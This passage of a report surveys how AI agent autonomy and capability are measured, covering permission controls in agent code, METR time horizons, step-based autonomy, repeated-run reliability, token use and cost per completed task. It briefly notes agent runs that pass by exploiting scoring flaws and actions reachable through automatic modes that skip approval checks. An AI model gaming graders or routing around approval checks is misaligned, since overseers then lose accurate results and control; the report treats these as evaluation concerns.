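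- Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects. Of the 148 whose agents could run commands on the host computer, 93% had some kind of approval or authorisation control, but 30% had no container or similar barrier.
- Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 configuration files and found that fewer than 1% declared limits on the agent's permissions. That figure rests on only 31 confirmed cases and a search program that Madatha describes as fragile.
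- Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, checked 2,660 coding-agent setups and found that 6% approved broad classes of commands or tools in advance.

Approval controls can be nearly universal even when declared limits are rare, because developers build the controls into the agent's program and users seldom add limits in their own configuration files. Someone who read only those files would miss most of the controls.

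A control also doesn't necessarily cover every route to an action. Dai and colleagues found 123 projects in which an action that needs a check in interactive use might be reachable another way, such as through an automatic mode. They present these as cases to review, not confirmed faults. A rater who stopped reading after finding the approval check would rate such a project's autonomy too low.

The pilot's rule for orchestration has the opposite problem. It gives the higher mark if the code sets no limit on the number of interactions, even though a run can end in other ways. In AutoGen, for example, it can end when a particular phrase appears in the model's output (*$\lambda_A$*, 2026). *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which traces the loops in an agent's code and tests whether anything effectively limits them.

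Kapner and colleagues also show that good agreement doesn't guarantee a correct reading. One of them reviewed 743 of the automated judgments and agreed with 93% (kappa 0.76), but kappa was only 0.23 for the 157 that had needed a second check by an AI model. The scanner also made a mistake in cases that seemed easy. It treated blanket permission to use `find`, a file-search command, as permission to run anything, because `find` can launch other programs. A second program, written to check the scanner, made the same mistake. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still asks before it uses `find` to launch other programs. Correcting the error removed 62 findings. The pilot's three raters could likewise have agreed on a mark because they all misunderstood the same default.

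The later studies confirm that code inspection is feasible at scale and that explicit settings are fairly easy to read. None of them repeats the pilot's five-attribute scoring or compares it with what agents do in use, so they don't establish that the pilot's marks measure autonomy. Anyone repeating the scoring would also need new rules for other frameworks, since VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework* reports that AutoGen will get no new features, and Microsoft (2026) describes Agent Framework as its successor.

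### What the code can't show

Kapner and colleagues distinguish between what a file declares, how the agent's software interprets the declaration, and whether anyone uses it. Reading the file reveals only the first. The second can change with a software update. For example, Claude Code used to let a project's own settings file switch off permission checks, but it has ignored that setting since version 2.1.257, so the same line gives the agent more autonomy in older versions.

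Another difficulty is that an AutoGen application might have one agent that consults the user while several others work without asking anyone. Cihon and colleagues describe two of their ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, this way. Their scoring rule gives such a mixture the middle mark, but the consensus marks were "higher" for Dream Team and "lower" for GraphRAG. Either mark could be reasonable, depending on how much of the work passes through the agent that consults the user, but the setting alone doesn't show that.

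The marks also don't reflect what an agent needs approval for. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways of finding information. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions require approval.

Finally, the code can't show whether the person who approves an action has read the request. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of people who work with coding agents, found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between the activities they used the agents for. A project's code may not show some of that variation, because developers can keep personal settings elsewhere. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so most may have no reviewed record to compare with the code.

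## Tests of how hard a task an agent can finish

To measure how much work an agent can complete correctly, testers give it tasks with checkable results to do without human help, as in the first round of the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues proposed. They can't learn this from the agent's code, though the code can show what the agent is allowed to do.

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, which expresses an agent's capability in human working time. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced it in March 2025 and reports it for leading models in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

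### How to calculate a time horizon

The calculation has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the length is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8).
2. The agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.
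3. METR fits a curve to the results. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t: P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β).
4. Solving that equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p: horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The fit finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. The 50% horizon is h, because a task of length h has a predicted success rate of 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50%. The slope is β, and a higher value means success falls faster as tasks get longer. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR reduces their influence. A family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

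Suppose an agent has h = 8 hours and β = 0.7. For an 80% success rate, 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, and 0.25^(1/0.7) is about 0.138. The 80% horizon is therefore 8 × 0.138, or about 1.1 hours. The same two values give a horizon for any other success rate:

| Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 1.1 hours |
| 90% | 21 minutes |
| 95% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 41 seconds |

This agent's time horizon could be reported as eight hours or seven minutes, depending on the success rate required. The size of the gap depends heavily on the slope. With β = 1, the 50% horizon would still be eight hours, but the 80% horizon would be two hours.

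The bottom rows of the table depend almost entirely on the shape of the curve. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. That is reasonable for a research group, but it leaves out the success rates a business would want before letting an agent pay invoices by itself.

### What the number doesn't mean

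METR says that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might need only an hour or two for a task that takes a person eight hours. But the email-sorting agent described earlier can run all night even if its horizon is only a few minutes. Running times come from records of agents in use, not from these tests.

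The professionals who set the task lengths were new to each task, like a freelancer or a new hire. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a day. A software firm that estimated task lengths from its senior engineers' hours would overestimate what the agent could do.

A job also counts as a long task only if it is a single connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. The refund agent's night shift of 300 short cases would therefore still test short tasks.

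### Results up to November 2026

Until November 2026, METR's published estimates came from 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Only 31 of them took eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the set. The tasks soon became too easy to measure the best agents reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, Cotra (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. None of the tasks took longer than about 30 hours, so the upper half of that interval was longer than any task the agent had attempted. In May 2026 METR added an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its estimates, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

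METR published its next results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

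At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold a year. METR's first estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or slightly more than threefold a year. The growth rate is better established than the "work week" figure because most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates.

The update also tested judgment, using tasks whose answers nobody can check quickly or automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

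Models are improving at the first of these tasks. A year earlier they were "clearly below the bar", and Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". But there are few judgment tasks, and each needs an expert to mark it, so METR can't yet fit a trend to them as it does for coding.

One likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so it works well for coding and mathematics, where a program can check thousands of attempts. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. A horizon of a week on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent should work unsupervised for a week on tasks like choosing a research direction.

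### Clean tasks and real work

The most common criticism of the time horizon is that its tasks are too tidy, because they come with complete instructions and a program can score them. METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. Its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and a follow-up found that they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

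Tests on real work support the objection. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap by comparing internal data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI with the horizons expected from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the expected horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

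These ratios are less precise than they look. Naam didn't have METR measurements for the models in question, so the expected horizons come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If more than a fifth of even the shortest jobs fail because the request was vague or the agent lacked a password, the 80% horizon falls to almost zero, however good the agent is at long tasks.

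The 33-fold gap therefore doesn't show that agents are 33 times less capable than METR's chart implies. But the internal figures may be the better guide for someone deciding which jobs to give an agent, because real jobs include vague requests and missing passwords.

### How good are the human timings?

The measure depends on knowing how long tasks take people, and METR often doesn't know this for long tasks. It had successfully timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. Across all 228 tasks, 29% of the times were estimates, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

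The timings that do exist vary a lot. METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Because of these errors, the tasks listed as longest are more likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, so the results probably overstate what the best agents can do. One attempt to correct for this lowered the leading 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

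Another flaw has the opposite effect, making the horizons too short. METR averages only the successful human attempts, although the people who failed would presumably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failed attempts and got horizons 28% to 47% longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

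In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, however, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles too and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change if the errors were proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger engineers to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

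### Sensitivity to the curve and the tasks

METR tested its own formula by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the agent had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed record was strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

This happens because the formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so the curve can fit a few careless failures there only if its slope is shallow. A shallow slope also implies more success on very long tasks, which raises the 50% horizon. Without those failures, the curve became steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

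METR then tried other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR responds to the objection that these changes mostly stay within the published confidence intervals, which are very wide. A company that chose one agent over another because its 50% horizon was 20% longer would be relying on a difference that another curve could erase.

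In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian made a more basic change by dropping the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. They reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising an AI's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted unseen results better than the standard method's did on all 12 of their measures.

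This matters most for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Outside the flat region, the relationship between human time and difficulty was close to what METR assumes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that a new set of longer tasks could contain another flat or steep stretch. If tasks of 20 and 60 hours were equally hard for an AI, a small improvement could triple its horizon.

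The choice of tasks affects the horizon more than the choice of curve does. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228 and changed its testing software, the horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. For Opus 4.6, leaving out the 34 publicly available tasks would have cut the horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven. METR traced most of that difference to a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well, and Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. A horizon is most informative to a buyer when the tested tasks resemble the buyer's own.

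### Counting steps instead of hours

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, avoid human times altogether. They object that these mix up the difficulty of a task with the ability of whoever did it. Their paper from March 2026 defines an agent's autonomy as the highest task complexity at which its success rate stays at or above a chosen threshold:

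Autonomy = max {k : SR(k) ≥ H}

Here SR(k) is the success rate on tasks with k steps, and H is the threshold. To count steps, the researchers used software to group an agent's recorded actions into meaningful units. For example, several mouse clicks might make up the single step of adjusting the font in a slide's title. As a check, they had a language model compare tasks that differed by one step, and it rated the task with the extra step as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons.

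In this report's terms, this is a measure of capability, not autonomy. It resembles a time horizon, but it uses steps instead of hours, and a company picks the success rate first. With a threshold of 80%, for instance, "implement a reinforcement algorithm" might turn out to be too complex for an agent to do in one go. The recommendation would then be to split the job into simpler parts and assign those.

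The formula can overstate an agent's autonomy if success doesn't fall steadily with complexity. Consider an agent that succeeds on 85% of one-step tasks, 70% of two-step tasks, 82% of three-step tasks and 60% of four-step tasks. With an 80% threshold, its autonomy is 3, even though it misses the threshold on two-step tasks. A safer rule would stop before the first level where the agent misses the threshold, which would give this agent a 1. This matters in practice because Wang and colleagues found that agents struggled to find information and to coordinate with others particularly on simpler tasks.

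The researchers applied the measure to existing records from 43 benchmarks, grouped by field of work:

- In software engineering, where agents performed among their best, success still dropped sharply as the number of steps increased.
- Agents could handle more complex tasks in design.
- In most fields other than computing, business and office work, there were few or no tasks with more than six steps, so nobody can tell how far an agent could go.
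- Across fields, agents did best at self-contained work such as analysis and producing documents.

The third finding applies well beyond this measure. Computing and mathematics account for most of the benchmark tasks but only 7.6% of US employment. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet management accounts for only 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%. A law firm would learn very little about how complex a case an agent could handle from published tests, whether they measure steps or hours.

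### Succeeding every time

Agents with the same 50% success rate can be very different. One might have an even chance on every task, while another always completes half of the tasks and never the rest. METR found that GPT-5 was in between. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

Researchers tell such agents apart by the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed, written pass^k. The table compares three hypothetical agents that each have a 50% success rate on a single try. The third follows the GPT-5 pattern and has a 50% chance of success on its mixed tasks.

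| Agent | One run succeeds | Four runs all succeed | At least one of four succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 6% | 94% |
| Always completes half, never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A third always, a third never, a third mixed | 50% | 35% | 65% |

The first agent is useful if someone can easily recognise a good result, because trying again usually works. Trying again doesn't help with the second agent, but its owner can learn which tasks it can do and rely on it for those. If a firm picks four different tasks at random and needs all of them to succeed, each of the three agents has about a 6% chance.

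When an AI agent attempts the same task several times, it tends to succeed every time or fail every time. Nguyen and Fithian looked at the repeated runs of each AI on each task and found that 83% of these sets were all successes or all failures. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and the chance of success had depended only on the AI and the task's length.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports a related result by Merlet Echavarría, who used METR's data to estimate the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. For the 1.1 tasks, this length was on average 2.39 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. For the agent with an eight-hour horizon, it would be about three hours and 20 minutes. Raising the single-try success rate to the fourth power would overstate the gap, giving only 44 minutes, because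 it assumes the agent has the same chance on every task of a given length.

A tester with a limited number of runs can still estimate pass^k. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, there are 70 ways to choose four of those runs, and in 15 of them all four are successes. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 15 ÷ 70, or 21%. Raising the observed 75% success rate to the fourth power would give 32%, but this shortcut is too optimistic on average. With eight runs per task, the estimate for any single task is very rough, so the tester should average over many tasks.

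An agent that succeeds consistently on short tasks may not do so on long ones. In 2025 the researcher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. An agent that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks would then succeed on 64% of two-hour tasks. Ord later concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on, because agents succeeded on long tasks more often than a constant risk predicts.

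Zhao shows mathematically that the time-horizon curve can't establish whether an agent's risk of failure falls during a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve even if the risk stays constant or rises during each one. Repeated runs help to separate these possibilities, but only if the beginning of a long task is as easy as the same work done as a separate task.

Zhao ran four experiments with two openly available models, which carried out a sequence of steps that a program could check one by one. When Zhao doubled the number of steps, average accuracy fell on the first steps, even though these were the same in both versions. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists that the model had to read in the prompt. The steps were artificial, so the size of the effect could be quite different in office work or programming. Still, a business that has tested its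 agent only on one-hour jobs shouldn't assume the same accuracy in the first hour of an eight-hour job. It could measure this by checking the work at fixed points during some of the long jobs.

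## What a task consumes in tokens, money and human time

Two agents can pass the same test, but one might spend 50 cents on a task while the other spends $20 and needs an engineer to check its work twice. The money and human time an agent needs largely determine whether it is worth using. These amounts are only weakly connected to autonomy, though they can look like a measure of it because an agent that works alone for hours usually uses a lot of tokens.

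### Six measures of consumption

| Measure | What it counts | Why a high figure might suggest autonomy | What else it might mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | The agent did a lot of work between instructions | It kept rereading the same files |
| Tool calls | Actions such as searches, edits and payments | It took many steps by itself | It repeated a step that kept failing |
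| Elapsed time | Time from request to result | It ran for a long time unattended | The supplier was slow, or a clerk was at lunch |
| Computing or energy | Processor time or electricity | It did a lot of work | The model is large, or the task involved heavy calculations |
| Money | Tokens at the supplier's prices, plus tools and computing | It did a lot of work | The model is expensive |
| Human attention | Minutes people spend instructing, answering, checking and correcting | It doesn't; a low figure might | A low figure might mean that nobody checked the work |

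Human attention is the closest of the six to autonomy, since it measures what people do. But it includes both directing an agent and checking its work afterwards. An agent that writes a report overnight without help is highly autonomous, even if someone spends an hour checking the report the next morning.

In a review of ways to measure capability, METR (2026) recommends counting all the resources a task uses, including money for model fees, people's time and whatever the agent's experiments consume. Few researchers do this. The two largest sets of figures below cover tokens and either money or elapsed time, but not energy or minutes of human attention.

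### More tokens don't mean more autonomy

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 32 scenarios, such as building a board game from scratch. It reports an average of 90 tool calls and one million tokens per scenario. The scenarios contain 138 tasks in all, up to five each, so the average is about 21 tool calls and 230,000 tokens per task. The one-million average looks low, because even the models that used the fewest tokens used 1.2 million per scenario.

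The benchmark also measures how much help an agent needs. If a piece of work scores below 60%, another AI model plays the user and explains which requirements the agent missed. The agent then tries again. Li and colleagues interpret a lower number of attempts as stronger autonomy. Here are four of the nine models:

| Model | Tokens per scenario | Hours per scenario | Attempts per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
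| GPT-5.2 | 3.4 million | 0.6 | 1.46 | 56.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.8 million | 0.3 | 1.46 | 46.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.2 million | 0.3 | 1.55 | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 1.2 million | 1.4 | 1.79 | 27.0% |

The agents' token counts did not show which of them could work alone. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro needed the same amount of help, but GPT-5.2 used almost twice as many tokens. Grok and Qwen used the same number of tokens, but Qwen needed more help, took more than four times as long and did much worse work.

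A better model may also use fewer tokens for the same job. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared successive models on tasks they could solve. Newer models generated fewer tokens per solution on four of six benchmarks. If a company upgrades its agent's model and token use falls by a third, the agent may be just as autonomous as before but more efficient.

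### Why reading costs more than writing

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of agents' token use. The study covers eight models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, three versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model attempted the same 500 programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. All the models used the same scaffold and attempted each problem four times, for a total of 16,000 runs.

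On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single coding question. Most were input tokens, which the model reads, rather than output tokens, which it writes, because each prompt repeats the session's history.

Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. It reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 12,000 at the second, and so on. Over n steps, it reads:

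Input tokens = 10,000 × n + 2,000 × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

That comes to 2.95 million tokens read over 50 steps and 10.9 million over 100, so doubling the length of the session almost quadruples the reading. Even if the model wrote all the added text itself, it would have written only 100,000 tokens in the first 50 steps.

Suppliers reduce this cost by caching. They store the results of processing earlier text and charge much less when the model reads it again. Bai and colleagues examined the bills for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that these discounted rereads were still the largest expense in every phase of the work, because they involved so many tokens.

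A file opened early in a task uses more tokens than the same file opened later, because the agent rereads its history at each step. Opening a 20,000-token file with 40 steps to go adds 800,000 tokens of reading by the end, while opening it with five steps to go adds only 100,000. A scaffold can limit this growth by replacing old history with a summary, though the summary might leave out something the agent needs later.

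### Does spending more bring success?

Bai and colleagues found that, in extreme cases, the same agent could use up to 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another on the same problem. On average, the highest token count among the four runs was about twice the lowest. A company that tries an agent once on each job will get only a rough idea of its normal bill.

When the researchers ranked each problem's four runs by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files again. An agent that repeats its work like this can consume a lot without accomplishing anything or becoming more independent.

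Agents also had trouble recognising when to give up. All eight models solved the same 230 problems and failed on another 100. They generally used more tokens on the problems they failed. The difference was less than half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Kimi K2.

These results don't show that a bigger budget is useless. A run may be expensive because it has already gone wrong, just as a long repair bill may reflect a badly damaged car. To find out whether extra spending helps, a tester has to raise the limit and see whether the agent solves more. McFadyen and colleagues did this with six models:

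| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
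| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

How much a higher token limit helps depends on the task. Raising the limit more than 600-fold barely helped with medical questions, while ten times as many tokens made a large difference in mathematics, though the mathematics result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. The gain on TerminalBench was small partly because the limit was raised only slightly, and all six models were still improving when they reached it.

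The gains would probably be smaller in ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit many answers and counted a run as successful if any of them was correct, so extra tokens could never lower the score. In half the runs, they also told the agent whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A business can expect the larger gain only if it has a cheap and reliable way to check answers, such as a good set of software tests.

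### Forecasting the bill

The time a task would take a person is only a modest guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.32 between experts' time estimates and token use, where 1 would mean the same order. About 7% of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour. A company therefore can't use a time horizon to predict what a particular job will cost.

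Another approach is to ask the agent to predict its own token use. Bai and colleagues had each agent do this after inspecting the code and before starting the repair. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, so even the best predictions accounted for only about 15% of the variation (0.39²). All the models tended to underestimate their use, especially of input tokens. Two older Claude models also spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the repair. GPT-5.2 kept this overhead below 6%, and its predictions were moderately accurate.

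Such estimates might be good enough to warn a user that a job looks expensive, but not to quote a fixed price. Because they are mostly too low, a company could improve its quotes by comparing past estimates with the actual bills and scaling new estimates up to match.

Forecasts improve once the agent is working. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model on records of earlier runs. It predicts how many steps remain and how much each will add to the history, then updates the forecast after every step. The calculations take about 33 milliseconds per run and require no extra queries to the agent's model.

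They tested it on 11,712 runs by six models and compared it with the best of four other methods in each case. Its average error was 14.5% lower, but this average hides a large difference between stages:

| When TokenCast makes the forecast | What it predicts | Change in error against the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task starts | The whole task | 2.2% higher |
| Before a model call | That call | 1.9% lower |
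| During a model call | That call | 30.4% lower |
| After a model call | The rest of the task | 27.8% lower |

TokenCast is no better than existing methods for deciding whether to start a job, but it is much better for deciding whether to continue one. For GPT-5.4 on software repairs, its forecasts were typically off by 144,000 tokens at the start and 80,000 in the later updates.

Ouyang and colleagues also replayed 288 recorded runs with different stopping rules. With rules based on the forecasts, the runs used 21.3% fewer tokens than with a fixed limit, and the same number reached their recorded end. However, a run can reach its end without solving the problem, and the replay didn't measure solutions. Before using such a rule, a company would need to check that it doesn't stop runs that were about to succeed.

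Anyone using TokenCast would need some records of their own tasks. On a new type of work, its errors were 31% to 47% larger than those of the agent's own estimates. After training on 20 tasks of the new type, its errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the agent's.

### The cost of a completed task

The price of one attempt can be misleading, because someone has to pay for the failures and for checking the results. Suppose each attempt costs m for the model and c for checking, and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the agent starts again. The expected cost E is the cost of the first attempt plus, if that attempt fails, the same expected cost again:

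E = (m + c) + (1 − p) × E

Solving for E gives:

Cost per completed task = (model cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula without the checking cost. Leaving out this cost can reverse the choice between two agents. Suppose one agent charges $4 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another charges $9 and succeeds 90% of the time. An engineer who earns $120 an hour takes 15 minutes to check each attempt, which costs $30.

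| | $4 agent | $9 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Cost per completed task, without checking | $8 | $10 |
| Cost per completed task, with checking | $68 | $43 |
| Engineer's time per completed task | 30 minutes | 17 minutes |

The $4 agent is cheaper only if checking costs less than $2.25 per attempt, or about a minute of the engineer's time. The success rate will matter more than the model's price for most work that a person has to read, but the cheaper agent may be the better choice when a program can check the work almost for free.

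The formula holds only if the engineer catches every failure. If the engineer misses one in five failures, the $4 agent appears to cost $57 per accepted task instead of $68, because the company makes fewer repeat attempts. But one in six of the accepted results is wrong, compared with about one in 46 for the $9 agent.

Retries also have to be independent, with the same chance of success each time. But the results on repeated runs showed that agents tend to succeed every time or fail every time on a given task. Suppose the $4 agent has a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Its overall success rate is still 50%, but the average cost is now $189, because the hard tasks cost $340 each. If it can never do some of the tasks, the cost of retrying those is infinite.

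A sensible company would stop retrying long before that and give the job to a person. If the engineer takes over after one failed attempt and needs an hour to do the work, the expected cost is:

Cost with a person as backup = m + c + (1 − p) × cost of the person's work

This comes to $94 for the $4 agent and $51 for the $9 agent, compared with $120 if the engineer does everything. The formula doesn't require independent retries, so it is probably the better one for work that an agent either can or can't do. METR cites GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, as an example of this approach. It includes the time and cost of expert review and of redoing failed work.

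### Benchmarks that report cost

To use either formula, a buyer needs the success rate and the cost per attempt. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) reports both for agents on nine benchmarks, based on more than 26,000 runs. It has paused adding new models, so it is now more useful as a method than as a guide to the best agent. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* also reports quality and cost, and compares whole agents instead of just the models inside them.

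A price or success rate measured in one scaffold may not apply in another. On ten AgencyBench scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8% in the researchers' own scaffold and 71.3% in Anthropic's. Princeton University found that the same model did far better on its CORE-Bench benchmark after a change of scaffold and some corrections to the grading.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the score at a range of budgets instead of one limit. This would help a buyer who can afford only $2 per attempt, since the agent that leads at $50 may not lead at $2. The buyer would still have to add the cost of checking, which depends on its own staff and standards.

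### Do longer tasks cost more per hour of work?

Time horizons have grown quickly, but they don't measure cost. If an agent's costs rise faster than the length of the tasks it can do, its longest tasks may be too expensive to be worth doing.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord argued that they may be. Ord calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon by the time the task takes a person. If an agent spends $26 on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $13, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

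Ord read the costs from a METR chart that shows how each agent's time horizon grows as its spending limit rises:

| Worker | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 |
| Grok 4, at its cheapest | $0.40 |
| Grok 4, where its horizon stops growing much | $13 |
| GPT-5, on 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5, on two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3, at its cheapest | $40 |
| o3, on 1.5-hour tasks | $350 |

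At these prices, o3 would cost over $500 for a 90-minute task that it fails half the time. Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that rising spending explains part of the growth in horizons, and that practical use will fall increasingly far behind them. He called the evidence moderate. It covers few models, and METR estimated the OpenAI models' prices from that of an older model, o1, so the true costs may be several times lower.

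A 2026 reply to Ord reached the opposite conclusion using METR's individual runs. It estimated that recent models complete tasks near their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and found no upward trend in this ratio. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons doubled about every three months.

The two analyses disagree mainly because they measure different costs. Ord used the spending limit needed to reach a given horizon. A 50% horizon also depends on successes with much longer tasks, so the limit has to be high enough to pay for those. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, yet its successful runs on tasks of that length had a median cost of $1.29. Dividing the limit by the horizon therefore overestimates the cost of a typical successful run.

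Ryan Greenblatt raised another problem with the chart in the discussion of *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. METR produced the curves by cutting agents off early rather than asking them to do their best on a small budget. An engineer who expects to have a week works differently from one who expects to have an hour, so stopping the first after an hour is a poor test of what the second could do.

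The reply has weaknesses too. Its main figures cover only successful runs, which tend to be cheaper, and including failures raised the ratio noticeably for o1 and o3. It also had to estimate prices from total token counts, because it lacked separate counts of the tokens the model read and wrote. Still, it uses more models and measures the cost of actual runs, so it is better evidence about whether the typical successful task has become relatively more expensive. Ord's figures are more relevant to someone who wants to push an agent to its limit.

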